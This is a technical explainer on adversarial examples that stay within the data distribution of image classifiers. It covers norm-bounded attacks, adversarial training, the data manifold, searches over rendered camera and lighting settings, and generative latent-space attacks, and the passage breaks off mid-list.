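# Adversarial examples that stay within the data distribution

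## Background: adversarial examples, the data distribution and what "robust" means

An adversarial example is an input, found by deliberate search, that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The usual setting is image classification, in which a model takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An attacker starts from a photograph that the model labels correctly and changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. The picture still shows, say, a cat, but the model now labels it "truck". Researchers have known about such inputs for more than a decade. Defences have improved since, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that neural networks are still far from matching human vision at resisting adversarial examples.

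Most work on adversarial examples deals with small pixel changes, which usually produce pictures that no camera would have recorded. Many researchers therefore came to treat adversarial examples as abnormal inputs from outside the training distribution. But an attacker can also move the camera slightly to one side and take a new picture. This picture is as ordinary as the old one, yet a classifier trained on exactly such pictures can still fail on it. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, found many such failures in computer-rendered scenes, using models with standard training.

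### The norm-bounded attack

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, which makes 3,072 numbers. Call the list $x$ and its correct label $y$. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the model with weights $\theta$ puts less probability on $y$; training pushes it down. An attacker pushes it up, within a limit:

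$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image and the double bars measure its size. The subscript $\infty$ means that the size is the largest change to any single pixel value, so $\varepsilon = 8/255$ lets each value move by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The subscript 2 means that the size is the Euclidean length of the whole change. An attack under such a limit is called a norm-bounded attack, and the set of images within the limit is called the ball around $x$. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defences, allows 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs.

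The limit also means that nobody has to check whether an attack has changed an image's true label. Croce and colleagues adopted thresholds small enough that an ordinary image should keep its label anywhere in the ball. Attacks without such a limit may require that check.

The standard method of attack is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the reference. It has three steps:

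1. Pick a random starting image inside the ball around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. For each value, the gradient gives the direction that makes the model's answer worse. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
3. Wherever a value has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, set it back to the edge of the permitted range. Then return to step 2 with the new image.

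In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the pull back into the ball and $\mathrm{sgn}$ for the sign of each entry:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

The name includes "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

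The climb may not reach the worst image in the ball, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the climb from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The peaks were far apart, but their heights were tightly clustered, with no outliers, in both ordinary models and models they had hardened against the attack. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture has held up well enough that the method is still standard, but it applies only to images inside the ball.

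### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Adversarial training is training on attacked inputs that the trainer generates along the way. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack from the last section. For the outer minimum, training searches for weights that keep the loss low on the worst image the attack finds, averaged over images and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In practice the trainer takes a batch of images, runs projected gradient descent against the current weights, updates the weights on the attacked images, and repeats. With the seven attack steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, each update takes about eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

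The robustness gained from adversarial training depends heavily on the quality of the inner attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the single-step method at the same bound, the networks overfitted to its narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to the multi-step attack. When they trained with the multi-step attack in 2017, their network correctly classified 87.3% of untouched CIFAR-10 test images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same design reached 95.2% on untouched images after ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered that accuracy by about eight points. In the edition of the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues printed, the top model reaches 92.23% on untouched images and 66.56% under attack, helped by extra training data.

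The second number in each pair is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack. Ideally, it would be the share of test images for which no permitted change causes an error. Nobody can compute that for large networks, and even for a single-layer network the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently. Researchers instead report the share that survived the attacks they tried. This is an upper bound on the ideal quantity, because a better attack might break some of the survivors. The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. For the model at the top of the printed edition, AutoAttack alone gave 66.58%, and a further attack lowered this to 66.56%. Such a small drop is reassuring, but other defences have fared worse.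 Some made gradients useless to the attacker without making the model more robust, and their reported accuracy collapsed under attacks designed specifically for them.

Ordinary training doesn't provide this protection. Salvatore and colleagues report that an ordinarily trained network had 94.78% accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255.

In this field, a robust model is one trained to withstand norm-bounded attacks. It may not withstand other kinds of attack. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small norm-bounded changes as "necessary but not sufficient". Mądry and colleagues found that accuracy on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, fell sharply soon after the attack exceeded the size used in training.

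### The data distribution, its support and the data manifold

Training and test data come from some source, such as a set of cameras, a web crawl or a rendering program. The data distribution is the probability distribution of the images and labels from that source. Test accuracy estimates how often a model is right on new samples from it. The support of the distribution is the set of inputs it can produce (formally, the smallest closed set with probability one). Some inputs in the support are more probable than others. If we treat pixel values as continuous, every individual image has probability zero, so we compare probability densities, also called likelihoods, instead.

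The data manifold is a model of the support's shape in which natural images lie on a curved, low-dimensional surface inside the space of all possible pixel arrays. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) gives a simple example. A generative model, meaning a function $g$ that turns random codes into realistic inputs, takes a single number $z$ and returns the point $(\cos 2\pi z, \sin 2\pi z)$ in the plane. Its outputs form a circle. Each point has two coordinates, but one number is enough to determine it, and a point chosen at random in the plane will almost never lie on the circle.

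For photographs the gap in dimension is much wider. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 dimensions out of 3,072. They use distances between nearest neighbours, a method that gives too low a number unless the sample is enormous, so 20 is better read as a lower bound. Even after a generous correction, some 3,000 directions would take an image off the surface and few would keep it there.

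That arithmetic makes it natural to suppose that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, and researchers have long done so. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used neural density models to argue that attacked images sit mainly in low-probability regions of the training distribution, and built a defence that moves a suspect image back towards the training data before classifying it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, called the off-manifold view "widely accepted" and supplied some of the best evidence for it. They made a synthetic dataset, FONTS, by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating letters from 1,000 typefaces, so they knew the manifold exactly. They then attacked ordinary classifiers with norm-bounded changes and, for each attacked letter, searched the transformation parameters for the closest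 letter on the manifold. This was almost always the original letter, which meant that the attack had pushed the image away from the manifold at nearly a right angle.

Some recent work still relies on this belief. *GeoDetect* (2026) describes a detector for attacks on vision-language models, which match images with text. The detector assumes that clean inputs stay close to a manifold in the model's internal representation and that attacked inputs end up at least some minimum distance away. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists several other defences and attacks built on the same idea.

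The FONTS experiment shows where an unrestricted attack ends up. Leaving the manifold is the easy way to fool a well-trained classifier, so an attack that stops at the first error will leave it. Finding out whether errors also exist on the manifold requires searching there. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, did this for data on concentric spheres. Its attack increases the loss as projected gradient descent does, but after every step it rescales the point to its original length. The point therefore stays on its own sphere, which keeps it in the support and in its class. This attack found errors, as did Stutz and colleagues when they restricted their search to the manifold of letters.

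### What counts as an in-distribution adversarial example

Take a starting input $x$ with true label $y$, and let $f$ be the model's decision. A new input $\tilde{x}$, found by search, is an in-distribution adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

- **Support:** $\tilde{x}$ lies in the support of the data distribution.
- **Label:** the true label is still $y$. Under the data distribution $p$, this means $p(y\mid\tilde{x}) > p(y'\mid\tilde{x})$ for every other label $y'$.
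- **Error:** the model gets it wrong, $f(\tilde{x}) \neq y$.

The label condition comes from Definition 1 of Stutz and colleagues, who apply it to on-manifold adversarial examples. These are the same notion, with the support modelled as a manifold.

Each condition excludes inputs that people easily mistake for adversarial examples within the data distribution. Without the support condition, every successful norm-bounded attack would qualify. The label condition matters most when the search moves along the manifold, since it may then cross from one class into another. If an attacker redraws a handwritten "5" until it is really a "6", a model that answers "6" is correct, and scoring it against the old label would wrongly count an error. Stutz and colleagues raise this objection to a well-known theoretical argument that accuracy and robustness must conflict, because the adversary in that argument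 may change the true label. The probabilities in the label condition belong to the true distribution, which nobody knows for natural images, so checking the condition takes indirect methods that need separate discussion.

The definition does not limit how far $\tilde{x}$ can be from the starting input, so the two may differ in every pixel. The starting input provides the label and the point where the search begins.

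A perfect classifier, meaning one that always returns the most probable label under $p$, also has no in-distribution adversarial examples, because no point in the support meets both the label condition and the error condition. This is why Stutz and colleagues regard on-manifold adversarial examples as generalisation errors, the same sort of mistake that a test set measures. A test set is a random sample from $p$, so a region of errors that holds one ten-thousandth of the probability will hardly affect the accuracy. An adversarial search starts from a nearby point and looks for errors, so it can find that region however little probability it holds.

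### Two distances to a changed answer

Fawzi and colleagues put the contrast between the two kinds of attack into two measurements. They assume that images come from a generator $g$, which turns a code $z$, drawn from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, into an image $x = g(z)$. The space of codes is the latent space. The in-distribution robustness of the classifier $f$ at $x$ is the smallest change in the image that alters the decision while the image stays within the range of the generator:

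$$r_{\mathrm{in}}(x) = \min_{r}\; \|g(z+r) - x\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(g(z+r)) \neq f(x)$$

The attacker moves the code by $r$, but the distance is measured between images. Unconstrained robustness drops the generator and admits any change to the pixels:

$$r_{\mathrm{unc}}(x) = \min_{r}\; \|r\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r) \neq f(x)$$

For every classifier and every image $x$, the unconstrained distance $r_{\mathrm{unc}}(x)$ is at most the in-distribution distance $r_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$. If $g(z+r)$ is the nearest image in the generator's range on which the decision changes, then adding the pixel change $g(z+r) - x$ to $x$ changes the decision. The unconstrained minimum is taken over all pixel changes that do this, so it cannot be larger than the size of this one.

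The nearest adversarial example can be closer than the nearest one that stays within the data distribution. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin, $x$ is the point $(1, 0)$, and the classifier changes its answer as soon as the first coordinate drops to 0.8. The nearest point where the answer changes is $(0.8, 0)$, at a distance of 0.2, but the distribution never produces that point. An attacker who has to remain on the circle must go as far as $(0.8, 0.6)$, which is about 0.63 away in a straight line.

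By this inequality, if a model withstands every change up to 8/255 around an image, then no in-distribution adversarial example exists within that ball. The guarantee doesn't cover images outside the ball, which include many ordinary variations. For example, turning the camera by one degree shifts the edges in the picture, and many pixel values near them change by far more than 8/255. Two images can therefore show nearly the same scene but have very different pixel values. Fawzi and colleagues therefore also consider a third distance, the length of the smallest change to the generator's code that alters the model's decision. For a good generator, this distance comes closer to measuring change in the scene.

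Neither measure refers to the true label, so both count any change in the model's decision, including the correct change when a "5" has become a "6". A small $r_{\mathrm{in}}$ shows that the model's decision boundary is near, but showing that the boundary is in the wrong place also requires the label condition. Fawzi and colleagues also prove upper limits on both distances for any classifier, which is one explanation of why such errors lie so close to ordinary inputs.

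### In the support, probable, natural-looking

Discussions of this subject tend to mix up three standards for calling an image normal: that it lies in the support of the data distribution, that it has high probability under that distribution, and that it looks natural to people. An image can meet any one of these standards and fail another.

A busy, finely textured picture can lie in the support of the data distribution and still have very low probability. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) presents a model that assigns a probability to each ImageNet picture, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The model's highest-probability samples typically show single objects on plain backgrounds, while its lowest-probability samples are full of dense texture. Both kinds are legitimate samples, but there are so many possible textures that each receives a tiny share of the probability.

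An image can have high probability without looking natural. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and steered them towards the images they assign the highest likelihood. The results were blank images, blurred images and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. On the same faces, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how small the image file became after compression. Trained models only approximate the data distribution, so these results do not prove that a blurred face is probable among real photographs. But a model's likelihood is usually the only one available to anyone who wants to apply the standard.

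An ordinary adversarial example can look natural and still lie outside the support of the data distribution. Stutz and colleagues point out that in EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, certain background pixels have the same value in every image. Brightening one of them by a single step out of 255 produces an image that looks unchanged to a reader but has probability zero. Definitions of attacks based on appearance include such images. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), for example, uses human judgement to decide which images count as realistic and expressly includes those with small perturbations. An attack is natural-looking if people take its result for an ordinary input, but whether that result is also in distribution has to be checked separately.

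Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, uses a coin to show a deeper fault in the probability standard. If a coin comes up heads very slightly more often than tails, the most probable long run of tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw a program simulate that run would suspect a bug. A common repair is to ask for a typical probability instead of a high one. This fails for a perfectly fair coin, because every run has the same probability and all of them are therefore typical. Theis argues that such scores give the probability of the input on the assumption that it came from the distribution, when the open question is whether it did. Densities also depend on the units, so rewriting the same data on another scale can change the ranking of inputs by density, whereas membership of the support does not change under any smooth, reversible rewriting.

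Theis also stresses that realism is relative to a distribution. A white digit on a black square is a poor example of a natural photograph but a good draw from MNIST. Support also depends on the distribution, so calling an attack "in distribution" means little unless we specify which one. The natural choice is the distribution that supplied the training data.

The support is the cleanest of the three standards, but researchers can check it only where they know the distribution, as they do when they build the data source themselves. On the spheres, checking the length of the vector is enough. Stutz and colleagues know which shifts and rotations FONTS allows. Madan and colleagues draw camera and lighting settings for their rendered scenes from fixed ranges, so any image with settings inside those ranges could have appeared in training. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) uses synthetic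 datasets for the same reason, and also argues that "out-of-distribution" applies poorly to a single image.

For natural photographs, the support has to be approximated, usually by the range of a generator trained on them. The generator may be unable to produce some ordinary images and may produce others that are unrealistic. Stutz and colleagues trained separate generators on the characters of EMNIST, the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST and the celebrity faces of CelebA, and found that most of the faces their attack produced were not very realistic. A generator's range is also too broad to represent the support well, because a normal distribution gives every code some probability, however extreme, so even malformed outputs count as possible. To avoid the worst of these, Stutz and colleagues kept each entry of the code between −2 and 2. This precaution is sensible, but it reintroduces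 a probability cut-off into a standard that was meant to avoid one.

Real cameras raise the same difficulty. Sensors add random noise, and if that noise can take any value, every pixel array has a tiny chance of occurring, so the support is the whole space. The support condition then excludes images only if we ignore the noise or set a threshold below which an image no longer counts as possible. Scenes rendered with fixed parameter ranges do not have this problem.

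## Searching over camera, lighting and other known scene parameters

A 3D renderer makes an image from a short list of numbers, which give the camera's position, direction and field of view, and the position and colour of each light. An attacker can search over these numbers instead of pixel values, so that every candidate is a picture a camera could have taken. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, searched in this way for renderer settings that make a given network misclassify a familiar object. They treated the failures as a problem of out-of-distribution inputs. That is a fair reading for a network trained on ordinary photographs, since a bus lying on its side looks different from the upright buses in its training data.

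Simpler searches rotate or shift a flat image. They vary only three numbers (an angle and two offsets), so an attacker can try a fine grid of combinations and keep the one the model handles worst. Training on randomly rotated and shifted copies protects only modestly against such a search, while training on the worst copies that a search finds protects more.

Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search*, point out that earlier researchers attributed all these failures to dataset bias, meaning that the altered images fall outside the training distribution. To test this explanation, they trained networks on the same range of views that their search would later cover. Their article is the journal version of the 2021 preprint. Its abstract repeats the preprint's main numerical results, but the methods and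 detailed tables described here come from the preprint.

### A dataset with known limits

Madan and colleagues took 3D models from ShapeNet, a public library, using 40 models in each of 11 categories. They rendered every model under 1,000 random settings, which makes 440,000 images, close to the half million they state. Each scene contains one object, one camera and one to four lights. They replaced every object's texture with the same plain material and kept the background constant, so a network can't use colour or surroundings to identify the category.

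The settings come from fixed ranges:

- **Camera, 10 numbers:** position (a random point on a sphere whose radius lies between 0.5 and 8 units), the point it looks at, the direction that counts as up, and a field of view between 35 and 100 degrees.
- **Each light, 11 numbers:** position (radius between 1 and 8), the point it faces, its height and width, and the strength of its red, green and blue.

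A scene with four lights therefore takes 54 numbers. We can check the support condition by comparing an image's settings with these ranges. The label condition is also easy to check, because moving the camera does not change the object's class.

Madan and colleagues trained seven networks on this data in the standard way, without adversarial training. Four were convolutional networks: a ResNet18 trained from scratch, a ResNet18 that started from pretrained weights, and two networks designed to tolerate sideways shifts of the image. The other three (ViT, DeiT and a distilled DeiT) were transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

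### How CMA-Search works

The attack, CMA-Search, uses an optimiser called the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES. It needs only the network's output, never its gradients. For the camera it runs as follows:

1. Draw a new scene and confirm that the network classifies it correctly. Set the mean $\mu$ to its camera settings $x_{\text{init}}$ and the covariance matrix $C$ to the identity.
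2. Draw $\lambda$ new camera settings from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$, and render an image from each.
3. Run the network on these images. If it gives any of them a wrong label, stop and return the settings of that image.
4. Otherwise, rank the images by the probability the network gives to the correct label, lowest first.
5. Update $\mu$ and $C$ from the best-ranked settings and return to step 2. Give up after 15 generations.

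In simplified form, with $x_{(1)}, \dots, x_{(k)}$ for the $k$ best settings, $w_i$ for weights that sum to one and $c$ for a learning rate, the update is

$$\mu' = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, x_{(i)}, \qquad C' = (1-c)\,C + c\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,(x_{(i)}-\mu)(x_{(i)}-\mu)^{\top}$$

The mean moves towards the settings that lowered the network's confidence most, and the covariance stretches along the directions of those settings. If the network's confidence in recognising a chair fell whenever the camera rose and tilted down at the same time, the next generation will contain more cameras that do both. The same procedure works on the light settings.

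A normal distribution is unbounded, so some samples can fall outside the permitted ranges. Madan and colleagues write that their constraints keep every reported error inside the distribution, but their published pseudocode doesn't check this. The check takes only one comparison per number, so they probably ran it and left it out of the pseudocode.

They turned to CMA-ES because gradient descent through a differentiable renderer struggled to find errors inside the ranges, which they attribute to the small number of dimensions. A pixel attack on CIFAR-10 changes each of 3,072 values by a tiny amount, and the effects on the loss add up. A search over camera position alone has only three values, so each must move a long way, and the gradient at the starting point poorly predicts the loss after such a long step. The loss over camera settings is also rugged. CMA-ES copes better with this because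 it samples a whole neighbourhood and compares the outcomes without using gradients. Earlier gradient-based searches avoided the shortage of dimensions by adding more, for example with neural renderers, whose internal activations serve as a large set of scene parameters. Gradients through a heavy renderer can also need more memory than a graphics card has.

Gradients work well in some searches of this kind. A project at Carnegie Mellon University compared random sampling, CMA-ES and gradient ascent over camera changes for models that estimate depth from an image. Gradient ascent converged faster than the other two and found more severe model failures, with every representation of camera rotation the project tested. *Adversarial Robustness in Discontinuous Spaces via Alternating Sampling Descent* (2023) alternates CMA sampling with projected gradient descent. The case against gradients in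 few dimensions therefore holds for Madan and colleagues' renderer and task, but perhaps not much further.

### Attack rates by architecture

The attack rate is the share of correctly classified starting images from which the search finds a misclassified image. The table also lists each network's accuracy on new images of the same 3D models. The mean change is the average Euclidean distance between the starting settings and those that produce the misclassified images, as a percentage of the parameters' range.

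| Network (all ordinarily trained) | Accuracy on fresh images | Camera: attack rate | Camera: mean change | Light: attack rate | Light: mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-Aliased Network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Truly Shift Invariant Network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
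| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

Small camera movements made every network fail more often than lighting changes did, and the transformers did worst. The two shift-tolerant designs had lower camera attack rates than the plain ResNet18, but camera attacks still succeeded from about half of the starting images. These designs tolerate shifts within the image plane, but moving the camera in three dimensions also changes which parts of the object are visible.

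A camera coordinate can range from −8 to 8. If the average change of 1.83% is relative to that range, it is about 0.3 units. That would swing a camera four units from the object by about 4 degrees, which few people would notice, but it would swing a camera half a unit away by more than 30 degrees. The 1.83% figure averages over both cases. It also covers only successful searches, since a failed search has no endpoint to measure.

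### Two boxes that a single question can separate

Accuracy on the rendered images is modest, so some of the errors might occur because the networks had not learned the task well. Madan and colleagues also ran the search on a simple task where this is not a concern. Points in $D$ dimensions belong to one of two classes, with every coordinate uniform between −10 and 10 in the first class and between 20 and 40 in the second. Checking whether any one coordinate is above 15 is enough to tell the classes apart, and a decision tree learns this easily. They trained small fully connected networks on the data and, apart from a few with very little training data, attacked only those with more than 99% accuracy on held-out points. For each network they started from 1,000 correctly classified points, repeated the process 10 times, and ran the search for up to 1,500 generations.

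The attack rate stayed close to 100% until the training set became very large. The networks were almost perfect on random test points, yet from nearly every point a search could reach an error without leaving the box. More training data pushed the errors further from the starting points. Past a critical size, most of them lay outside the box, where they no longer count, so the attack rate fell. The critical size grew almost a hundredfold from 20 dimensions to 100, and in 500 dimensions even 10 million training points were not enough.

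Suppose, for example, that a network has learned to answer "second class" whenever the average of the coordinates exceeds 5. The threshold should be between 10 and 20, so the network misclassifies every point of the first class whose average lies between 5 and 10. But for the first class, the average of many independent coordinates is usually close to zero. In 20 dimensions, only a few in 100,000 of its points have an average above 5. In 100 dimensions the share is far below one in a trillion, so no training or test set will include a point that exposes the mistake. A search can easily find such points by raising all the coordinates together.

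Madan and colleagues examined two-dimensional slices through the input space, each containing a starting point and the error found from it. The errors formed a single connected region next to the class boundary, cleanly separated from the correct answers, with no isolated errors elsewhere. The researchers take this as support for the theory that in many dimensions most data points lie close to a boundary between classes, so a slightly misplaced boundary is enough to cause errors near them. The evidence is good for the boxes, but they could not draw such slices for the rendered objects, where the boundary between a chair and a table is hard to define, so the claim that the same mechanism operates there rests on analogy.

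Networks trained on large datasets varied a great deal in their attack rates, and Madan and colleagues traced the source. They chose one network with a low attack rate, trained on 100,000 points in 20 dimensions, and changed one random ingredient at a time:

| Ingredient changed | Attack rate |
|---|---|
| Random draws inside CMA-Search | 14% ± 16 |
| Order of updates during training | 22% ± 9 |
| Sample of training points | 8% ± 6 |
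| Initial weights of the network | 99% ± 3 |

The initial weights accounted for nearly all of the difference. The experiment began with a network that had already done well, so the 99% means that its initialisation was lucky and that most others at this dataset size are bad. Test accuracy would not have distinguished the good initialisations from the bad ones.

In 100 dimensions, Madan and colleagues tried to repair the networks by adding 20,000 errors found by CMA-Search to the 100,000 training points and training again. The attack rate stayed at 100%. They had expected this because the errors lie within the distribution, so adding them only makes the training set slightly larger. But this reasoning conflicts with their own theory. If the networks fail because random samples almost never land near the class boundary, then 20,000 points from that region should help far more than 20,000 ordinary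 ones. A better explanation may be that the region is so large that the retrained network misplaces its boundary somewhere else.

They call this robust training and conclude that current defences are insufficient. But they retrained only once, on a fixed set of errors. Adversarial training would repeat the search after every update, so it would also attack any boundary that the retraining had newly misplaced. *Adversarial Robustness in Discontinuous Spaces via Alternating Sampling Descent* applies that kind of training to pose, lighting and materials. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) does something similar for viewpoints. Its method learns a distribution of bad viewpoints for each object, shares these distributions among objects of the same class (bad viewpoints for one chair tend to be bad for others), and fine-tunes the classifier on a mixture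 of natural images and views drawn from them. The paper also introduces IM3D, a test set of 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 ImageNet classes. The failed retraining in 100 dimensions is therefore weak evidence about what these methods can do for real viewpoints, where far fewer parameters vary.

### What the rendered-image results establish

The seven networks classified between 58% and 82% of fresh images correctly. This is well above the 9% expected from guessing among 11 categories, but far below the accuracy of the near-perfect classifiers of the two boxes. Their ranking by camera attack rate is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by accuracy, with attack rates ranging from about 85% for the three transformers to 45% for the Anti-Aliased Network. Seven networks are too few to prove much, but we would expect this pattern if the search mostly exposed errors already included in the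 test error rate. Madan and colleagues also found no clear pattern in the camera settings of the misclassified test images, which were spread over the whole range.

When errors are this common and widespread, finding one somewhere in the distribution is easy. For ResNet18, which has an error rate of 25%, ten random scenes contain at least one error about 94% of the time. But the search finds errors very close to images that the network gets right, and that needs explaining.

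The preprint omits an obvious baseline, which is to draw the same number of settings at random from a small neighbourhood of the start. It also gives no value for $\lambda$, the number of draws per generation, but the usual CMA-ES default for ten parameters is ten, which would allow up to 150 images per search. If only 0.8% of the settings around each start caused errors, 150 random draws would match the 71% that CMA-Search reached. The local share could easily be that high in a network that fails on a quarter of all scenes. The Carnegie Mellon project reports that CMA-ES searches more efficiently than random sampling, but on a different task.

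If random sampling found errors as well as the search method does, the errors would be so dense that a slightly careless photographer would hit them without any attacker. That would make the practical problem worse and the search method less important. If random sampling did much worse, the errors would be confined to rare regions that only an adversary would find, which is closer to the usual idea of an adversarial example.

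The sample is also small because rendering is slow. Each rate for images comes from 20 starting images, repeated 10 times. If every repeat used new starting images, there were 200 searches, and the 71% for ResNet18 has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. The gap between the transformers and the convolutional networks is too large for this error to explain, but the difference between 42% and 40% under changes of light is not. If the repeats reused the same 20 images, the margin grows to about 20 points, and even the advantage of the pretrained ResNet18 over the one trained from scratch could be chance.

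The preprint reports no test in which people looked at the failing views. Madan and colleagues note that people have trouble with upside-down objects and unusual viewpoints, while the networks' errors are not concentrated there, but their evidence about people comes from psychology experiments on other images. The scenes include cameras half a unit from an untextured object, at any angle, so some views may show little more than a grey surface, and a person might not be able to name the object either. The label would still be formally correct, because it records which object model was rendered, but the network's mistake might be a reasonable one. Showing people each starting image beside the view that the search found would help to settle this.

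In this experiment, networks trained on half a million images drawn evenly from the full range of views still change their answers between neighbouring views inside that range, so dataset bias can't explain the changes in these networks. The result is solid, but narrower than the phrase "adversarial examples in object recognition" suggests.

### From rendered objects to photographs

ImageNet photographs don't come with camera settings, so Madan and colleagues replaced the renderer with a model that takes one photograph and predicts how the scene would look from a slightly different position. The model can move the camera along three axes but can't change its direction, the field of view or the lighting. CMA-Search over these three offsets found misclassified views for a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and for CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Neither is a robust model. Madan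 and colleagues show selected examples but give no attack rate. The view-predicting model wasn't trained on ImageNet and sometimes produced blurred pictures, which they left out. They describe the results as only approximately in distribution. In the journal article, they report that the findings extend to Co3D, a collection of real objects in many poses.

Photographs vary in background, weather and the color of objects such as cars, as well as in camera position. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, search over such changes by searching over sentences that describe them. Their Adversarial Scenario Attack uses a small multimodal language model, Gemma 4 E4B, and an image editor that follows written instructions, FLUX.2 [klein]. The attacker sees the classifier's confidence scores but not its weights or gradients, and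 may query the classifier at most 100 times per image.

In each round the language model looks at the photograph and its label and writes three instructions: one for the background, one for the weather or atmosphere, and one for the material or colour of the object. The editor carries out each of them. The attack then scores each edited image by the margin

$$J = \max_{c \neq y} F_c(x') - F_y(x')$$

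where $x'$ is the edited image, $y$ the true label and $F_c$ the classifier's confidence in class $c$. A positive margin means that the classifier is wrong. If no edit succeeds, the language model receives the winner and the losers and writes more specific versions of the winner in the next round. Before that, the attack joins the instructions together one at a time, best first, and keeps each addition only if the margin improves. The procedure resembles CMA-Search, with a language model in place of the normal distribution.

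Song and colleagues ran it on 1,000 images from an ImageNet-compatible set against eight classifiers:

| Classifier | Training | Attack success | Mean queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 94.1% | 9.1 |
| ConvNeXt | ordinary | 87.2% | 13.8 |
| Swin | ordinary | 89.3% | 12.8 |
| DeiT | ordinary | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| Vision Mamba | ordinary | 90.9% | 11.2 |
| MambaVision | ordinary | 77.9% | 14.5 |
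| Inception-ResNet-v2 | adversarial | 95.9% | 7.8 |
| Inception-v3 | adversarial | 97.7% | 6.1 |

The strongest earlier attack in the comparison reached 82.6% on ResNet-50, but only 23.8% on Swin and 26.6% on DeiT. The two adversarially trained classifiers were the easiest to fool. Both are early examples trained on single-step attacks, a kind of training that gave Mądry and colleagues' networks no resistance to stronger attacks, so their results don't show that modern robust models are weak against changes of weather or background.

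It is harder to judge whether all of these successes are errors than it was with rendered chairs. The language model that wrote the editing instructions also judged the results, and no people checked the images. An edit counts only if the model, comparing the pictures side by side, agrees that the main object is unchanged and the result is plausible. Between 0.9% and 6.5% of the instructions named another ImageNet category, for example by putting a second object in the new background. Song and colleagues did not count it as a success when the classifier then answered with that category. Nobody can check whether the edited pictures lie within the support of ImageNet's distribution, so they count only as natural-looking attacks.

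Some instructions also worked on other photographs. Song and colleagues reused each successful instruction, unchanged, on 50 new images of the same class, for 430 classes. Instructions found against Swin led to errors on 43.4% of the new images, averaged over 11 classifiers. They interpret this as a sign of weaknesses shared across whole classes of images. However, the figure needs a baseline, because their count as described includes images that the classifier would have got wrong without any edit. A stripped-down version of the attack, with no guidance, feedback or combining of instructions, reached 31.1% on the same measure, so the guided search accounts for about 12 points.

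## Searching the latent space of a generative model

Most photographs come without a list of camera and lighting settings, so an attacker can instead train a generative model on the same kind of images and search over its latent codes, much as Madan and colleagues searched over camera positions. Each code decodes to a complete image, and nearby codes usually give similar images that differ in, for example, the slant of a letter or the length of a sleeve.

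### Encode, perturb, decode

The attack uses an encoder, which turns an image into a code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. Stutz and colleagues run it in four steps:

1. Encode the starting image $x$, whose label is $y$, as the code $z$.
2. Add a change $\zeta$ to the code, decode the result and compute the classifier's loss on the decoded image.
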